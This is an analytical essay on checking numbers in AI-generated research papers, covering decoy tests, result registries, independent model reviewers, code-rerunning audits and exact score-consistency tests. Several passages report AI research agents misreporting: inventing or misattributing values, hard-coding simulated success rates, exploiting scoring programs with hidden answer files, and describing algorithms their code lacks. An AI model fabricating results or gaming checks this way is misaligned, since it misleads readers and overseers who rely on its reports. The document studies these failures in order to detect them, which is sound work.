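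Adding the decoy test to the context score cuts the acceptance rate for decoys from 18.9% to 1.3%. On the human-labelled sample, it loses 17 traceable claims and stops only one more unsupported one. Of the 53 unsupported numbers in that sample, 47 are wrong-source values, where the error is usually clear from the entry's label. The other six are "not found" numbers, too few to measure how well the test catches invented values that happen to land near a plausible label. For an auditor worried about fabricated numbers, the last column matters more.

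A plain match is certain for a traceable number and 87% likely for a decoy, so the likelihood ratio is 1.1 to 1 in favour of the number being traceable. The full program certifies about 35% of traceable numbers, after correction for sampling, and 1.3% of decoys, a ratio of about 27 to 1. This is close to the 28 to 1 for a single cell with a stated convention in the constructed table.

The full program certified 85 claims, of which 78 (92%) were traceable, with a 95% confidence interval from 84 to 97%. In the held-out sample alone, 27 of 29 were traceable. But most of the numbers in these papers were genuine. In a paper made up mainly of invented values, the program would have few genuine numbers to certify, so a larger share of its certifications would be wrong.

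Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried replacing the word count with sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. With its threshold set for the same precision as the full program, the embedding version certified only 21 claims, compared with 57 for the word count. An exact comparison of words preserves small differences between labels, such as the "std" in "rel_l2_std" that distinguishes a standard deviation from a mean.

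They also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to label the claims using the evidence that the annotators had seen first: the text around each number and its three best matches. It recognised 95% of the traceable claims, far more than the program. But it also accepted 19 of the 47 wrong-source claims, while the program accepted seven of all 53 unsupported ones. Like a hurried reader, the model seems to accept a value if its label roughly fits. It accepted none of the six "not found" values, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small and nobody tested the model on decoys. The two methods work well together. Among the claims that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable.

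### Decoys in protein research

Biologists who identify proteins have relied on decoys for about two decades. They cut proteins into short pieces called peptides, measure the fragments of each in a mass spectrometer, and have software search a database for the peptide that best fits each measurement. Most such software returns a best match even for measurements that no peptide in the database could explain, as *Target-decoy search strategy for increased confidence in large-scale protein identifications* (2007) points out. A free search through logs has the same weakness, because it can turn up a match for a number that was invented.

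The remedy is to add decoys, peptides that are certain to be wrong, to the search (Elias and Gygi, 2010, *Target-Decoy Search Strategy for Mass Spectrometry-Based Proteomics*). Researchers make them by reversing or shuffling the letters of real peptides. For each measurement, they compare the best real peptide with the best decoy, and the higher score wins (Emery, Hasam and colleagues, 2019, *Multiple competition-based FDR control for peptide detection*). If 1,000 real peptides and ten decoys win, about ten of the 1,000 are probably wrong.

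Emery and colleagues also point out that with one decoy per target, the rank-based p-value can only be 1/2 or 1, which is too coarse for most purposes. The number checker uses ten decoys, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/11. A wrong value that is no different from its neighbours would therefore outscore all ten decoys at most 1 time in 11, or about 9%. The measured rate for the decoy test alone is lower, at 3.8%, as expected when ties count against the claim.

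The estimate in protein research assumes that a wrong match is as likely to fall on a real peptide as on a decoy. The corresponding assumption for numbers is shakier. A misattributed number is unlike a decoy because it is in the files by definition. An invented number may not be much like one either. The decoys for a claim of 0.4583 all lie between 0.4573 and 0.4593, while an agent that wanted to show an improvement might print 0.48. So the 1.3% is the rate at which the program certifies slightly wrong values. The rate for flattering inventions could be higher or lower, depending on how many numbers in the files are close to the values an agent would invent.

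### Averages that nobody saved

The checker looks up stored values and does no calculations on them except converting percentages. If an agent logged results from five seeds and worked out the mean while writing, the mean isn't in the files, so the checker can't certify it. An obvious improvement would be to compute the missing means. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not test this, but the constructed table suggests what the drawback would be.

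For dataset A, the five stored scores cover five of the 28 plausible values, or 18%. Adding the mean of all five seeds brings this to six, or 21%. Allowing the mean of any subset raises it to the 68% counted earlier. Allowing one average per group of runs therefore adds few matches, while allowing an average of any runs in the group would match most invented values. Real files hold thousands of entries, and the same choice would apply to each group of seeds. If medians, maxima and differences from a baseline were also allowed, almost any number would match something.

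The context score would not help, because an average the auditor computes has no label of its own. Its words would have to come from its seeds' labels, and the mean of seeds a, b and d would get the same words as the mean of all five.

Adding the mean of every subset of seeds to the search would keep the decoy test from certifying a correct number. The ten decoys for the honest mean, 71.8, run from 70.8 to 72.8 in steps of 0.2, excluding 71.8, and subset means match all of them except 72.6. If all the subset means share the same words, nine decoys tie with the claim and p is 10/11, or 0.91. Refusing to certify the number is sensible, since the search would have matched almost any nearby value too, but it means that an auditor can't enlarge the search without limit and still expect matches to count. If the number is labelled "mean of five seeds", the auditor can add only that average.

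### Reading "unverified" as "false"

The strict thresholds make certification convincing, but they also cause the program to miss most genuine numbers. It certified 34% of the traceable claims in the held-out sample and 39% in the part of the first sample kept for testing. The annotators could therefore trace most of the claims that it did not certify, 57% in the held-out sample and 72% in the first. The 72% may be somewhat too high, because when the first annotator relabelled 20 of the earlier claims without seeing the original labels, five changed, all to "wrong source".

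A missing certificate counts slightly against a number. About 65% of traceable numbers fail to get one, compared with 98.7% of decoys, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.5 to 1 against. This is a reason to move the number up the list for human checking, but it is far too weak to support an accusation.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable claims that the program had failed to certify. For 13, the right entry scored higher than any decoy but fell just short of certification, usually because the sentence reported several numbers and the extra words diluted the overlap. For six, neighbouring values in a dense grid of similar results matched equally well. For the other 18, the wrong entry scored best, most often a log line or an entry with a generic label. These causes have little to do with honesty, and an author could have avoided many of the misses by writing shorter sentences and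 giving results more descriptive names.

The program finished checking 99 submissions that contained numerical claims, and most of the others were too large. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8 to 17% for each of the other seven agents, including 14% for Claude Opus 5.5. It would be a mistake to read "not certified" as "false", which would imply that 86% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers were wrong.

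Yet 99% of its numbers occur somewhere in its result files, and the benchmark's judge, which checks only a few headline figures per paper, rated its integrity almost as highly as Sol's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of its uncertified claims by hand. Some were traceable values in sentences crowded with numbers, and others were values the agent had computed while writing, which don't appear in any file. They suggest that the agent's headline numbers are sound and much of the rest is hard to trace, but treat this as a hypothesis until someone labels a proper sample. They also recommend that agents insert numbers into their papers from the result files instead of retyping them, which would remove most of the misattribution they found and make the numbers much easier to check.

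## Number checks in AI research systems and in audits of their papers

Some builders of AI research systems now check a paper's numbers before the system releases it, and other groups audit finished papers from outside. Both kinds of check require someone to decide which conventions may explain a reported number, and four designs from 2026 each give that decision to a different party.

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns a research idea into a paper. The set of values allowed in that paper is fixed in advance. *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) instead uses a second language model to compare the manuscript with the result files and decide which values are acceptable. FabScore (Chen and colleagues) leaves that decision to a coding agent that can also run the code. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes Google's Chain-of-Evidence audit,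 which reruns the submitted code and compares the scores.

| Check | What a reported number has to match | Who chooses the convention |
|---|---|---|
| AutoResearchClaw | A stored mean, standard deviation or single-seed score | The designers, in advance |
| ARIS | The result files, as the reviewer reads them | A language model with written rules |
| FabScore | The logs, the code or a rerun | A coding agent, claim by claim |
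| Chain-of-Evidence audit | The score from a rerun | The task's scoring program |

### A closed list of stored values

While its experiments run, AutoResearchClaw records the values they produce in a registry. For each condition, such as one method under test, the registry holds the mean, the standard deviation and each seed's score. The agent that writes the paper can read the registry but can't change it, and it receives tables filled only from the registry. When the draft is finished, a program extracts every number and looks for it among the values stored for the same condition. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results has no match, the system rejects the whole document. In other sections, it replaces an unmatched number with a visible placeholder.

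For dataset A in the constructed table, the registry would hold the five seed scores and their mean, 71.8. It wouldn't hold 72.5, the mean of the best three runs, so the system would reject the imaginary paper whether its authors had computed that number or invented it.

The registry contains the best seed's accuracy, 73.1. Liu and colleagues describe checking the value and the condition, but they don't mention checking whether the sentence names the right statistic. If there is no such check, an agent could write "a mean accuracy of 73.1" and pass. This is an inference from their description, and nobody has reported testing it. The error is less likely in the tables, which are ready-made, than in the abstract, where the agent writes its own sentences.

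Even so, a short closed list is hard to fool. The six values cover 21% of the plausible values for A. Using the real ranges of A, B and C, three independently invented cells would all pass with probability

(6 × 6 × 6) / (28 × 23 × 20) = 1.7%,

compared with 40% for the search over all subsets of seeds. The registry achieves this without a table-wide rule, because it offers so few values per cell.

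The 1.7% figure applies only if the program allows no difference beyond rounding. Liu and colleagues don't give a tolerance, and even a small one would raise the figure a lot. If a number could differ from a stored value by 0.1, the registry would accept 16 of the 28 plausible values for A, or 57%. If it could differ by 1%, the registry would accept all 28.

They also don't say whether the program accepts derived values, such as differences and relative improvements. The mean score on A is 8.1 points higher than on B, but 8.1 isn't a stored value, so a program that accepted only stored values would reject a correct sentence reporting it. Accepting any difference between a stored score for A and a stored score for B would allow 36 differences, which cover 30 of the 50 one-decimal values (60%) between the smallest and the largest. The safe rule is to accept only the difference that the sentence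 describes, here the difference between the two means.

Liu and colleagues tested the registry by removing it. They ran the system on ten topics, three times each, and kept the best paper for each topic. With the registry, three of the ten papers scored high enough to count as accepted. Without it, five did, but three of those five contained values that did not appear in any measurement record. A manual audit found no fabrication in the papers from the full system.

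That is decent evidence that the registry prevents invented numbers, though the test covered only ten topics. It is weaker evidence about misattribution, because the audit's reported finding concerned values missing from the records, which the registry already checks for. A best seed's result presented as a mean would still be in the records. The test also doesn't measure how many correct numbers the system rejected.

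A number can also be in the registry and be useless. In one run on cross-validation, which estimates a model's performance by repeatedly holding out part of the data, the system compared eight strategies and recorded zero bias and zero variance for all of them. An automatic check flagged the identical results, but the run continued, and the paper passed because the zeros were real logged values.

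### An overall score with two possible weightings

Liu and colleagues' results for their own system show how much a convention can matter even when they disclose it. In fully automatic mode, the system's papers have a mean quality score of 4.03 out of 10 in one table and 5.62 in another. Both tables use the same ten topics, but the lower score comes from single runs, eight of which produced a valid paper, and the higher one comes from the best of three runs per topic.

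Another of their tables doesn't match its caption. It compares three systems on 20 scientific tasks: seven in biology, three in statistics and ten in particle physics. The caption describes the overall score as a run-weighted mean over all 20, with failed runs counted as zero. In the version below, the last two columns are recalculated from the three subject scores.

| System | Biology | Statistics | Physics | Overall, as printed | Weights 7, 3, 10 | Weights 7, 2, 1 |
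|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoResearchClaw | 0.912 | 0.898 | 0.489 | 0.867 | 0.698 | 0.867 |
| AIDE-ML | failed | 0.452 | failed | 0.090 | 0.068 | 0.090 |
| AI Scientist v2 | failed | 0.418 | failed | 0.084 | 0.063 | 0.084 |

The caption's weights reproduce none of the three overall scores, but weights of seven, two and one reproduce all of them. The text partly supports these weights. Liu and colleagues explain that they left one of the three statistics runs out of its subject mean because it lacked some result files, but they don't say that only one physics run counted.

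An auditor who allowed one to seven biology runs, one to three statistics runs and one to ten physics runs would have 210 conventions to try, and only this one fits the whole table. We can apply the bound K/N^m, counting the overall scores of the two rival systems as one cell because both depend only on the share of statistics runs. There are 424 three-decimal values between 0.489 and 0.912, and 453 between 0 and 0.452, so the bound is 210/(424 × 453), or about 0.1%.

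The bound overstates the strength of the match, because the list of 210 conventions came after the mismatch. The match still suggests that someone computed these overall scores from ten runs and that the caption is wrong or incomplete. The authors could settle this with the script. If all ten physics tasks belong in the mean at 0.489, the system's overall score falls from 0.867 to 0.698.

The value 0.867 probably came from a real calculation that differs from the published description. Checking it against a closed list of stored subject means would not have shown this, because the number would have been rejected. A free search would have accepted the number and might have ended there, without finding the difference.

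### A reviewer with no memory of the project

ARIS is a collection of instruction files that coding agents follow through a research project. Yang and colleagues assume that a single agent is unreliable on any long task. They write that an agent trying to raise its review score will use various methods to deceive the reviewer. So by default, ARIS pairs the model that does the work with a reviewer from a different model family, such as Claude with GPT.

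ARIS checks results in three stages. A reviewer inspects the scoring code, then the system decides which claims the results support, and finally a new reviewer compares the manuscript with the evidence. Under the instructions for this last stage, *paper-claim-audit* (updated in May 2026), the new reviewer receives the manuscript, the raw result files and the configurations, but not the project's notes, its summaries or any earlier audits. The reasoning is that the agent that ran the experiments knows what the results should be, and a reader without expectations is more likely to notice a wrong number.

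The instructions have explicit rules for several of the choices that make up a convention:

- Rounding may only shorten a number. A logged 84.7% can become 85% but not 85.3%.
- If a paper claims that a method "achieves 90.2%", and this is the best of five seeds with a mean of 87.1%, the reviewer checks whether the paper specifies an average, a median or a best result.
- If the paper claims an average over five seeds, the reviewer counts the runs in the files.
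- The reviewer recalculates relative improvements. An increase from 73.1 to 85.3 is 16.7%, so "improves by 15%" is an error.
- Methods that the paper compares must have the same settings in their configuration files.

These rules cover the error that AutoResearchClaw's registry probably misses. A reviewer who followed them would reject "a mean accuracy of 73.1" for dataset A and accept "73.1, the best of five seeds". The example about seeds lists an unexplained best seed as a failure, which suggests that when a paper doesn't name the statistic, the reviewer should treat the number as the mean of all seeds.

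The rules are less clear about 72.5. The reviewer could label it a "number mismatch", because no file contains it. A reviewer who noticed that it comes from the best three runs could instead choose "ambiguous mapping". The instructions don't define that label or say how it affects the overall verdict, whereas any material mismatch fails the paper. So in the hard case, an undisclosed convention, the outcome depends on whether the language model identifies the convention and which label it assigns.

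Even the rule for mismatches leaves the reviewer some discretion. The sample report in the instructions has two mismatches among 24 claims and a verdict of "warn". In the decision table, "warn" is for minor rounding problems, and a material mismatch should produce "fail". Perhaps the two mismatches are immaterial, but then the reviewer also decides what is material.

Withholding the project's notes has a cost. Suppose seed c crashed on dataset A, and the agent averaged the other four runs to get 72.2. If the only record of the crash is in the notes, the reviewer sees five runs and a mean that doesn't match them. Letting the reviewer read the notes would solve this, but it would also let the agent that wrote the paper supply the excuse. A better solution is to have the training program write the crash into the raw result files, where the reviewer can see it. (Yang and colleagues' overview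 also has the reviewer consult a ledger of claims from the second stage. The instructions are stricter and allow only the manuscript and the raw files.)

When a draft fails the check, the project continues, but the system marks the draft as unfit for submission and sends the mismatches to the agent that revises the paper. The agent can then correct the paper honestly, for example by replacing 90.2% with 87.1% or adding the words "best of five seeds". The second correction makes the number true, but readers still see the most flattering result.

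Yang and colleagues describe the three stages but report no error rate. They say that community reports and their own debugging revealed the kinds of misleading output the audit is meant to find. This shows that the problem exists, but judging how well the audit works would require knowing what share of wrong numbers it catches and what share of correct numbers it flags.

### An agent that reads and reruns the code

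Chen and colleagues measured part of this for FabScore. Their coding agent extracts the numerical results and figures from a paper as separate claims. It then reads the repository and runs the code when reading isn't enough. Each claim is classified as verified, unverifiable or one of three kinds of fabrication.

The fabrication rate of 21.2% mentioned earlier is the sum of three very unequal parts:

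| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Data fabrication | The paper's data differ from the data in the code | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code does something other than the paper describes | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The printed value differs from the result | 3.0% |

Claims in the largest group, experiment fabrication, may have numbers that match the logs perfectly. In one paper, an AI system reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5%, defined as the share of attempts that reached a goal. The evaluation script added random noise to a hard-coded success rate of 0.85. An auditor who looked only for the number could find it in the script's output, and rerunning the script would give a similar result. The auditor would have to read the code to see that no attempts took place. Simulated or hard-coded values account for 44.6% of the experiment fabrications, and wrong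 formulas for another 24.0%.

Most of the result fabrications conflict with saved files, but 10.2% conflict with a rerun and 2.9% are mathematically impossible. The 3.0% figure leaves out some wrong numbers, because the agent assigns a claim with several faults to the earliest one in the order data, experiment, result. A wrong number from a wrongly implemented experiment therefore counts as experiment fabrication.

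The fabrication rate also depends on whether the denominator includes the 28.8% of claims that the agent couldn't verify. Chen and colleagues include them. Without these claims, the rate would be 29.8%.

To test FabScore's verdicts, six AI researchers examined the fabrications it had detected in 30 papers. Two of them judged each case separately and then agreed on a verdict.

| Coding agent | Fabrications detected | Confirmed by people | Precision |
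|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 144 | 142 | 98.6% |
| Codex | 337 | 270 | 80.1% |

Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full study because false accusations are harmful. This is reasonable, but the table suggests that Claude Code missed many fabrications. People confirmed 270 fabrications that Codex found in the same 30 papers. If the two agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, Claude Code found at most 142 of at least 270, or 53%. The true share may be lower, because the researchers examined only detected fabrications and didn't measure how many either agent missed. The comparison also suggests that the 21.2% is an undercount by FabScore's own definition.

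The error analysis can't show whether the agents raised false alarms because they misunderstood how results had been averaged, since it sorts mistakes by verdict and has no category for aggregation. Such misunderstandings could explain very few false alarms by Claude Code. People disagreed with it in 25 cases, but 23 of these disagreements were only about the type of fabrication. In 18, the agent had noticed a conflict between the paper and the logs when the deeper fault was in the code. Only two of its 144 detections were false alarms, and people judged just one of those two claims to be verified. That false alarm may or may not have come from a misunderstood average.

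Codex raised 67 false alarms. In 54 of them, it labeled a claim an experiment fabrication when the researchers thought there wasn't enough evidence to decide. An unstated convention or a missing file could cause this disagreement, and the published counts don't separate the two.

The agent's instructions also affect how FabScore treats reporting conventions. Reporting the result of a different run from the one the paper names counts as result fabrication, so cherry-picking counts when the paper specifies the run. A value that is 100 times too large also counts, as long as the code matches the description. The instructions set no numerical tolerance for the stage in which the agent only reads files. They also exclude experimental settings, such as "3 random seeds", from the claims the agent extracts. FabScore therefore does not score a false statement about the number of seeds, although the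 agent may discover it while checking the mean.

Under these instructions, the agent must call a claim unverifiable if the repository contains no code and no results for it, because a verdict of fabrication requires visible evidence that contradicts the paper. This protects honest authors who published incomplete code. It also means that someone who invents a number and leaves no files can't receive the verdict of fabrication that someone who misreports a real experiment can.

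Agents4Science was a 2025 conference for research with AI systems as the main authors. FabScore verified 19.8% of the claims in its accepted papers and found 68.5% unverifiable. The rate of detected fabrication was much lower in accepted papers than in rejected ones, but with so many claims undecided, nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to better research.

### Running the submitted code again

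The Chain-of-Evidence audit independently reruns the submitted code and compares the resulting score with the one in the paper, which avoids most questions about stored values. The task's scoring program determines how the score is calculated. An auditor cannot average a different set of runs, because the rerun produces its own score.

Meng and Pfister report results for 75 papers by several AI research systems, including AutoResearchClaw and Google's own Science One Framework. The papers cover five problems in computer systems, such as scheduling database transactions. Google's system achieved what they call perfect score verification, and they write that some existing systems report scores that those systems' code doesn't fully reproduce. Google designed both the audit and the winning system around the principle that every claim should link to its evidence. The result shows that a system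 can be built to pass this check, but the ranking would be more convincing if another group had run the comparison.

They don't say how close the two scores have to be. The scores could be identical for a program that gives the same output every time, and Meng and Pfister describe many of the rival systems' solutions as simple deterministic methods. Scores from machine-learning training would rarely match exactly.

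Suppose the auditor retrains the five models for dataset A with new seeds. The standard error of each mean is 0.5, so the difference between two honest means has a standard deviation of about

0.5 × √2 = 0.7.

The auditor needs a tolerance of about 1.4 points to accept roughly 95% of honest papers. If the rerun averaged 71.8 again, the auditor would accept every value from 70.4 to 73.2, which includes all 28 plausible values for A. The auditor could still reject a claim of 80, but couldn't tell 71.8 from 72.5. Halving the tolerance would take four times as many seeds. Logs are better evidence here because the auditor can use them to recompute the original mean exactly.

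They also don't describe how they handle scale. A paper may print 85 where the scoring program returns 0.85, or report a cost in thousands of dollars where the program uses dollars. An auditor who accepts any factor of 10, 100 or 1,000 gives the paper several more chances to match. It is safer to take the unit from the column heading and allow only the conversion it implies. FabScore's instructions are strict about a factor of 100, as described above, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues' number checker allows it only where the paper prints a percent sign.

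A rerun can also confirm a dishonest score. If the submitted program reads the correct answers from a hidden file, it will do so again and get the same result. The audit therefore separately checks for code that exploits the scoring program, and in another check uses language models to compare the method described in the paper with the code. Meng and Pfister found that some systems described elaborate algorithms, such as "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers", when the submitted code was a simple rule. Score verification alone would have passed those papers if the simple rule earned the reported score.

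### What a language model could excuse

Of the four designs, ARIS and FabScore give a language model the most freedom to explain a number. How often they would excuse an invented one is still unknown. The closest measurement is the test by Alfaqeeh and colleagues described earlier, in which Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19 of 47 numbers that came from the wrong source. The model chose among stored values and didn't have to propose calculations. The ceiling of 53% for Claude Code covers missed fabrications of all kinds, including errors in the code, so it doesn't show how many the agent excused.

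A model that is free to calculate could do worse, because if it accepted any matching subset of seeds, it would excuse the 68% of invented values for A counted earlier. Few models would probably accept a subset without a reason, but language models are good at producing reasons, and a plausible reason for leaving out two runs isn't evidence that anyone left them out.

FabScore's procedure may increase this risk. When a claim requires execution, the agent checks it in a separate session, with instructions to verify only that claim. It can read notes from earlier sessions, but nothing requires it to use the same convention for the next cell. It could therefore explain A by the best three runs and B by all five, as in a free search. Nobody has tested whether it does so in practice. One could test this with little effort by replacing correct numbers in a few papers with decoys and counting how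 many the agent verifies.

ARIS's reviewer reads the whole manuscript at once, so it could notice that A and B need different conventions. None of its rules requires this check, although a competent reviewer might make it anyway. Its rule about counting runs would catch some cases, since a mean over three seeds can't be justified in a paper that claims five.

Both systems show the model the reported number before it looks for the evidence. ARIS instructs its reviewer to extract each number and then trace it to a file, and FabScore gives its agent a list of claims that includes their values. A model that has been shown 72.5 can work backwards to a calculation that produces it. To prevent this, an auditor could remove the results from the manuscript and ask the model to write down the calculation for each table from the text, the code and the configuration files. A separate program would then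 run that calculation on the logs and compare the output with the printed values. For dataset A in the constructed table, a model given only "mean over five seeds" would specify that mean, and the program would compute 71.8 and report the 0.7 difference from the printed 72.5 without an explanation.

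## Testing a short list of aggregation rules exactly: classification scores and retinal images

In some fields, authors use only two or three ways of calculating their results, and a program can test each one exactly, without a language model or logs. This works when a paper reports several scores from the same experiment, because the scores all depend on the same few counts.

*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) presents such tests for classifiers that sort items into two classes, such as diseased and healthy. The auditor supplies the reported scores, how they were rounded and the make-up of the test set. A program looks for whole-number counts of correct and incorrect predictions that would produce all the scores together. If no such counts exist, either a score or the auditor's assumption about the experiment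 is wrong. The mlscorecheck package, mentioned earlier, runs these tests.

### Three scores from two counts

Suppose a test set has p positive items (say, patients with a disease) and n negative ones, and a classifier gets tp of the positives and tn of the negatives right. *Sensitivity* is tp/p, *specificity* is tn/n, and accuracy is (tp + tn)/(p + n). Since p and n are known, tp and tn determine all three scores, along with 17 less common ones that the package supports.

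mlscorecheck's *Introduction* has an example with 100 positive and 200 negative items. The reported accuracy is 0.9567, the sensitivity 0.8545 and the specificity 0.9734. The accuracy is possible, because 287 correct answers out of 300 give 0.9567. But a sensitivity of 0.8545 would require the classifier to find 85.45 of the 100 positives, and the specificity would require 194.68 correct negatives. Even if fractions of a patient were allowed, the two would add up to 280.13 correct answers and an accuracy of 0.9338.

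The test is more useful when each score is possible on its own. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.975 instead, the model would classify 85 positives and 195 negatives correctly. Both scores are possible, and so is a total of 287 correct answers out of 300. But 85 and 195 add up to 280, so the three scores can't come from the same predictions.

A reader can do a rougher version of this check by eye. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it must lie between them. The error in this example is easy to miss because the accuracy of 0.9567 is within that range.

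### Searching the pooled counts

The simplest program tries every pair of counts. With 100 positives and 200 negatives, there are 101 × 201 = 20,301 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly. Fazekas and Kovács consider this practical up to about 10,000 test items. Image analysis needs a faster method because each pixel is an item and a test set can contain millions.

Their faster method fixes one count and uses the range allowed by rounding to work out the other. One example has 40 positives, 70 negatives and a reported accuracy of 0.927, which they allow to be off by 0.001. The number of correct answers must be between 101.86 and 102.08, so it is 102. If the number of true positives (tp) were 30, the number of true negatives (tn) would have to be 72, but there are only 70 negatives. So tp must be at least 32, and accuracy alone leaves nine possible pairs of tp and tn, from 32 and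 70 up to 40 and 62. For each tp, every other reported score gives its own range for tn, and a pair is possible only if its tn falls within all the ranges. The program has to try only the possible counts for the smaller class.

A second example contains a mistake that the method would catch. It has 1,000 positives, 6,000 negatives, an accuracy of 0.6801, a negative predictive value (the share of negative predictions that are right) of 0.9401 and an F1 score of 0.4004. According to both the preprint and the 2024 journal version, exactly two pairs of counts fit these scores, 743 correct positives with either 4,031 or 4,032 correct negatives. But these pairs give accuracies of 0.6820 and 0.6821, and no pair gives all three printed scores. The printed accuracy is probably a typo.

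### Mean of scores and score of means

Many papers report an average over several test sets. In *cross-validation*, researchers divide the data into parts called folds, then test on each fold a model trained on the others. They can then average the separate scores or pool the raw counts, as with the two alarm detectors earlier. Fazekas and Kovács call the first result the *mean of scores* and the second the *score of means*. (Averaging the counts instead of adding them up doesn't change the ratio.)

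In the following made-up example, there are two folds of 50 items each:

| | Positives correct | Negatives correct | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold 1 | 9 of 10 | 36 of 40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fold 2 | 20 of 40 | 8 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Mean of scores | | | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Score of means | 29 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The accuracies agree because the folds are the same size. The sensitivities differ by 0.12 because the mean of scores gives the 10 positives in the first fold as much weight as the 40 in the second.

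These folds are deliberately lopsided. Fazekas and Kovács also give an example with five nearly identical folds, where the two methods give sensitivities of 0.7391 and 0.7390 but other scores differ more. The precision is 0.7606 by one method and 0.7465 by the other, and the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, is 8.12 or 5.87. Fazekas and Kovács see no consensus about which method is better. Authors often don't say which they used, because they don't expect the choice to affect their conclusions.

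It does matter for an exact test. Suppose a paper reports the mean of scores from the table (0.70, 0.85 and 0.73) and an auditor assumes the authors pooled the counts. A sensitivity of 0.70 would mean 35 correct positives, and a specificity of about 0.85 would mean 42 or 43 correct negatives. The accuracy would then be 0.77 or 0.78, so the reported 0.73 fails the test even though none of the numbers is invented.

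### Averages over folds

The program can test a score of means by searching the pooled counts as before. A mean of scores is harder to test because each fold has its own two unknown counts. Five folds with ten positives and ten negatives each allow more than ten billion combinations. Fazekas and Kovács therefore use *integer linear programming*, a standard method for finding whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Each reported score gives two inequalities, one for each end of its rounding range.

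The method works for accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity), because each of these divides unknown counts by known constants. It doesn't work for precision, whose denominator is the unknown number of positive predictions. The test can't use precision or F1 scores that a paper has averaged over folds.

The two-fold example is small enough to solve by hand. This time the paper reports the score of means (0.58, 0.88 and 0.73), and the auditor wrongly assumes a mean of scores. Write tp₁ and tp₂ for the correct positives in the two folds, and tn₁ and tn₂ for the correct negatives. If the authors rounded to the nearest hundredth, the only whole-number possibilities are

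4tp₁ + tp₂ = 46 (sensitivity)

tn₁ + 4tn₂ = 70 (specificity)

tp₁ + tp₂ + tn₁ + tn₂ = 73 (accuracy).

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third leaves 3(tp₁ + tn₂) = 43. No whole numbers satisfy this, because 43 isn't divisible by three, so the test correctly rejects the assumption.

Suppose the authors may have cut off the extra digits instead of rounding. The three totals become 47, 71 and 73, and the last equation becomes 3(tp₁ + tn₂) = 45, which has solutions. One solution has 7 of 10 and 19 of 40 positives correct, and 39 of 40 and 8 of 10 negatives correct. The mean scores are then 0.5875, 0.8875 and 0.73, which match the paper once the extra digits are cut off, so the auditor's assumption now passes even though it is still wrong.

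### When the paper leaves out the averaging or the folds

If a paper doesn't specify the averaging method, the auditor can run both tests and reject the scores only if they fail both. An experiment on several datasets requires averaging over datasets as well as folds. mlscorecheck's *Binary classification* lists three sensible combinations of these averages and argues that there are hardly any others.

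The contents of the folds can also be unknown. If the researchers *stratified* the folds, giving each one nearly the same proportion of positives, the auditor can work out what each fold contained. If the paper doesn't mention stratification, the program has to try every way of dividing the positives among the folds. This is feasible with 30 positives, 300 negatives and five folds, where there are 673 ways, but it soon becomes too slow with more positives. Only some of mlscorecheck's tests support unknown folds.

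Each added possibility makes the test weaker. In the two-fold example, a sensitivity printed to two decimals has 101 possible values, from 0.00 to 1.00. Pooled counts can produce 51 of them, because there are 50 positives. Also allowing the mean over the two known folds raises this to 91, with exact halves rounded up. If the folds may have any composition, all 101 values can occur, so no reported sensitivity can fail the test by itself.

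The test is much stricter when one rule must reproduce several scores at once, as it was with the cells of a table. The three scores in the example have 101³, or 1,030,301, possible combinations. Pooled counts can produce 2,601 of these (0.25%). The mean over two known folds can produce 66,501 (6.5%), about 26 times as many, because the auditor can adjust four counts instead of two.

### Predicting premature birth

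Research on premature birth provides a real case with unknown folds. Several teams had tried to predict it from electrical recordings of the uterus, using a public dataset with 38 positive and 262 negative records, and had reported almost perfect scores. In *Overly optimistic prediction results on imbalanced data* (2021), Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt the methods of 11 such studies and couldn't reproduce the scores. They concluded that the likely cause was *oversampling* the data before dividing it into folds. The researchers had created artificial positive records that closely resembled the real ones, so the models were tested on near copies of records they had trained on.

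Fazekas and Kovács looked for the same error in one of these studies using only its published scores. The study reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a sensitivity of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733 from five-fold cross-validation. It also reported raising the number of positives to 244 with artificial records, but not whether those records were also in the test folds.

With the 38 real positives, there are 918 possible sets of folds, and none can produce the three scores as means. Pooling the counts doesn't work either, since 34 of 38 is 0.8947 and 35 of 38 is 0.9211. So neither method could have produced the published results from a five-fold test of the original records.

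With 244 positives, there are about 2.6 million possible sets of folds, and the program found a match at the 962nd. That match is hardly realistic. One of its folds has a single positive and 101 negatives, while another has 100 positives and one negative, which would practically never happen by chance. Luckily, the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because five balanced folds also reproduce all three scores:

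| Fold | Positives correct | Negatives correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 of 49 | 51 of 53 |
| 2 | 45 of 49 | 51 of 52 |
| 3 | 45 of 49 | 51 of 52 |
| 4 | 45 of 49 | 50 of 52 |
| 5 | 44 of 48 | 52 of 53 |

Fazekas and Kovács call their result a numerical confirmation of the earlier finding. The failure with 38 positives is stronger evidence than the match with 244. The match would mean little if the auditor had tried different numbers of positives until one fitted, but 244 came from the study's own text.

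They also measured how often the test detects this kind of error. In 1,000 simulated experiments, they drew random numbers of correct answers for a dataset with 262 negatives and positives oversampled to 262, then tested the scores as if there were only 38 positives. The test detected the error in 71% of the experiments when scores were printed to four decimals, and in fewer when they were printed to two or three.

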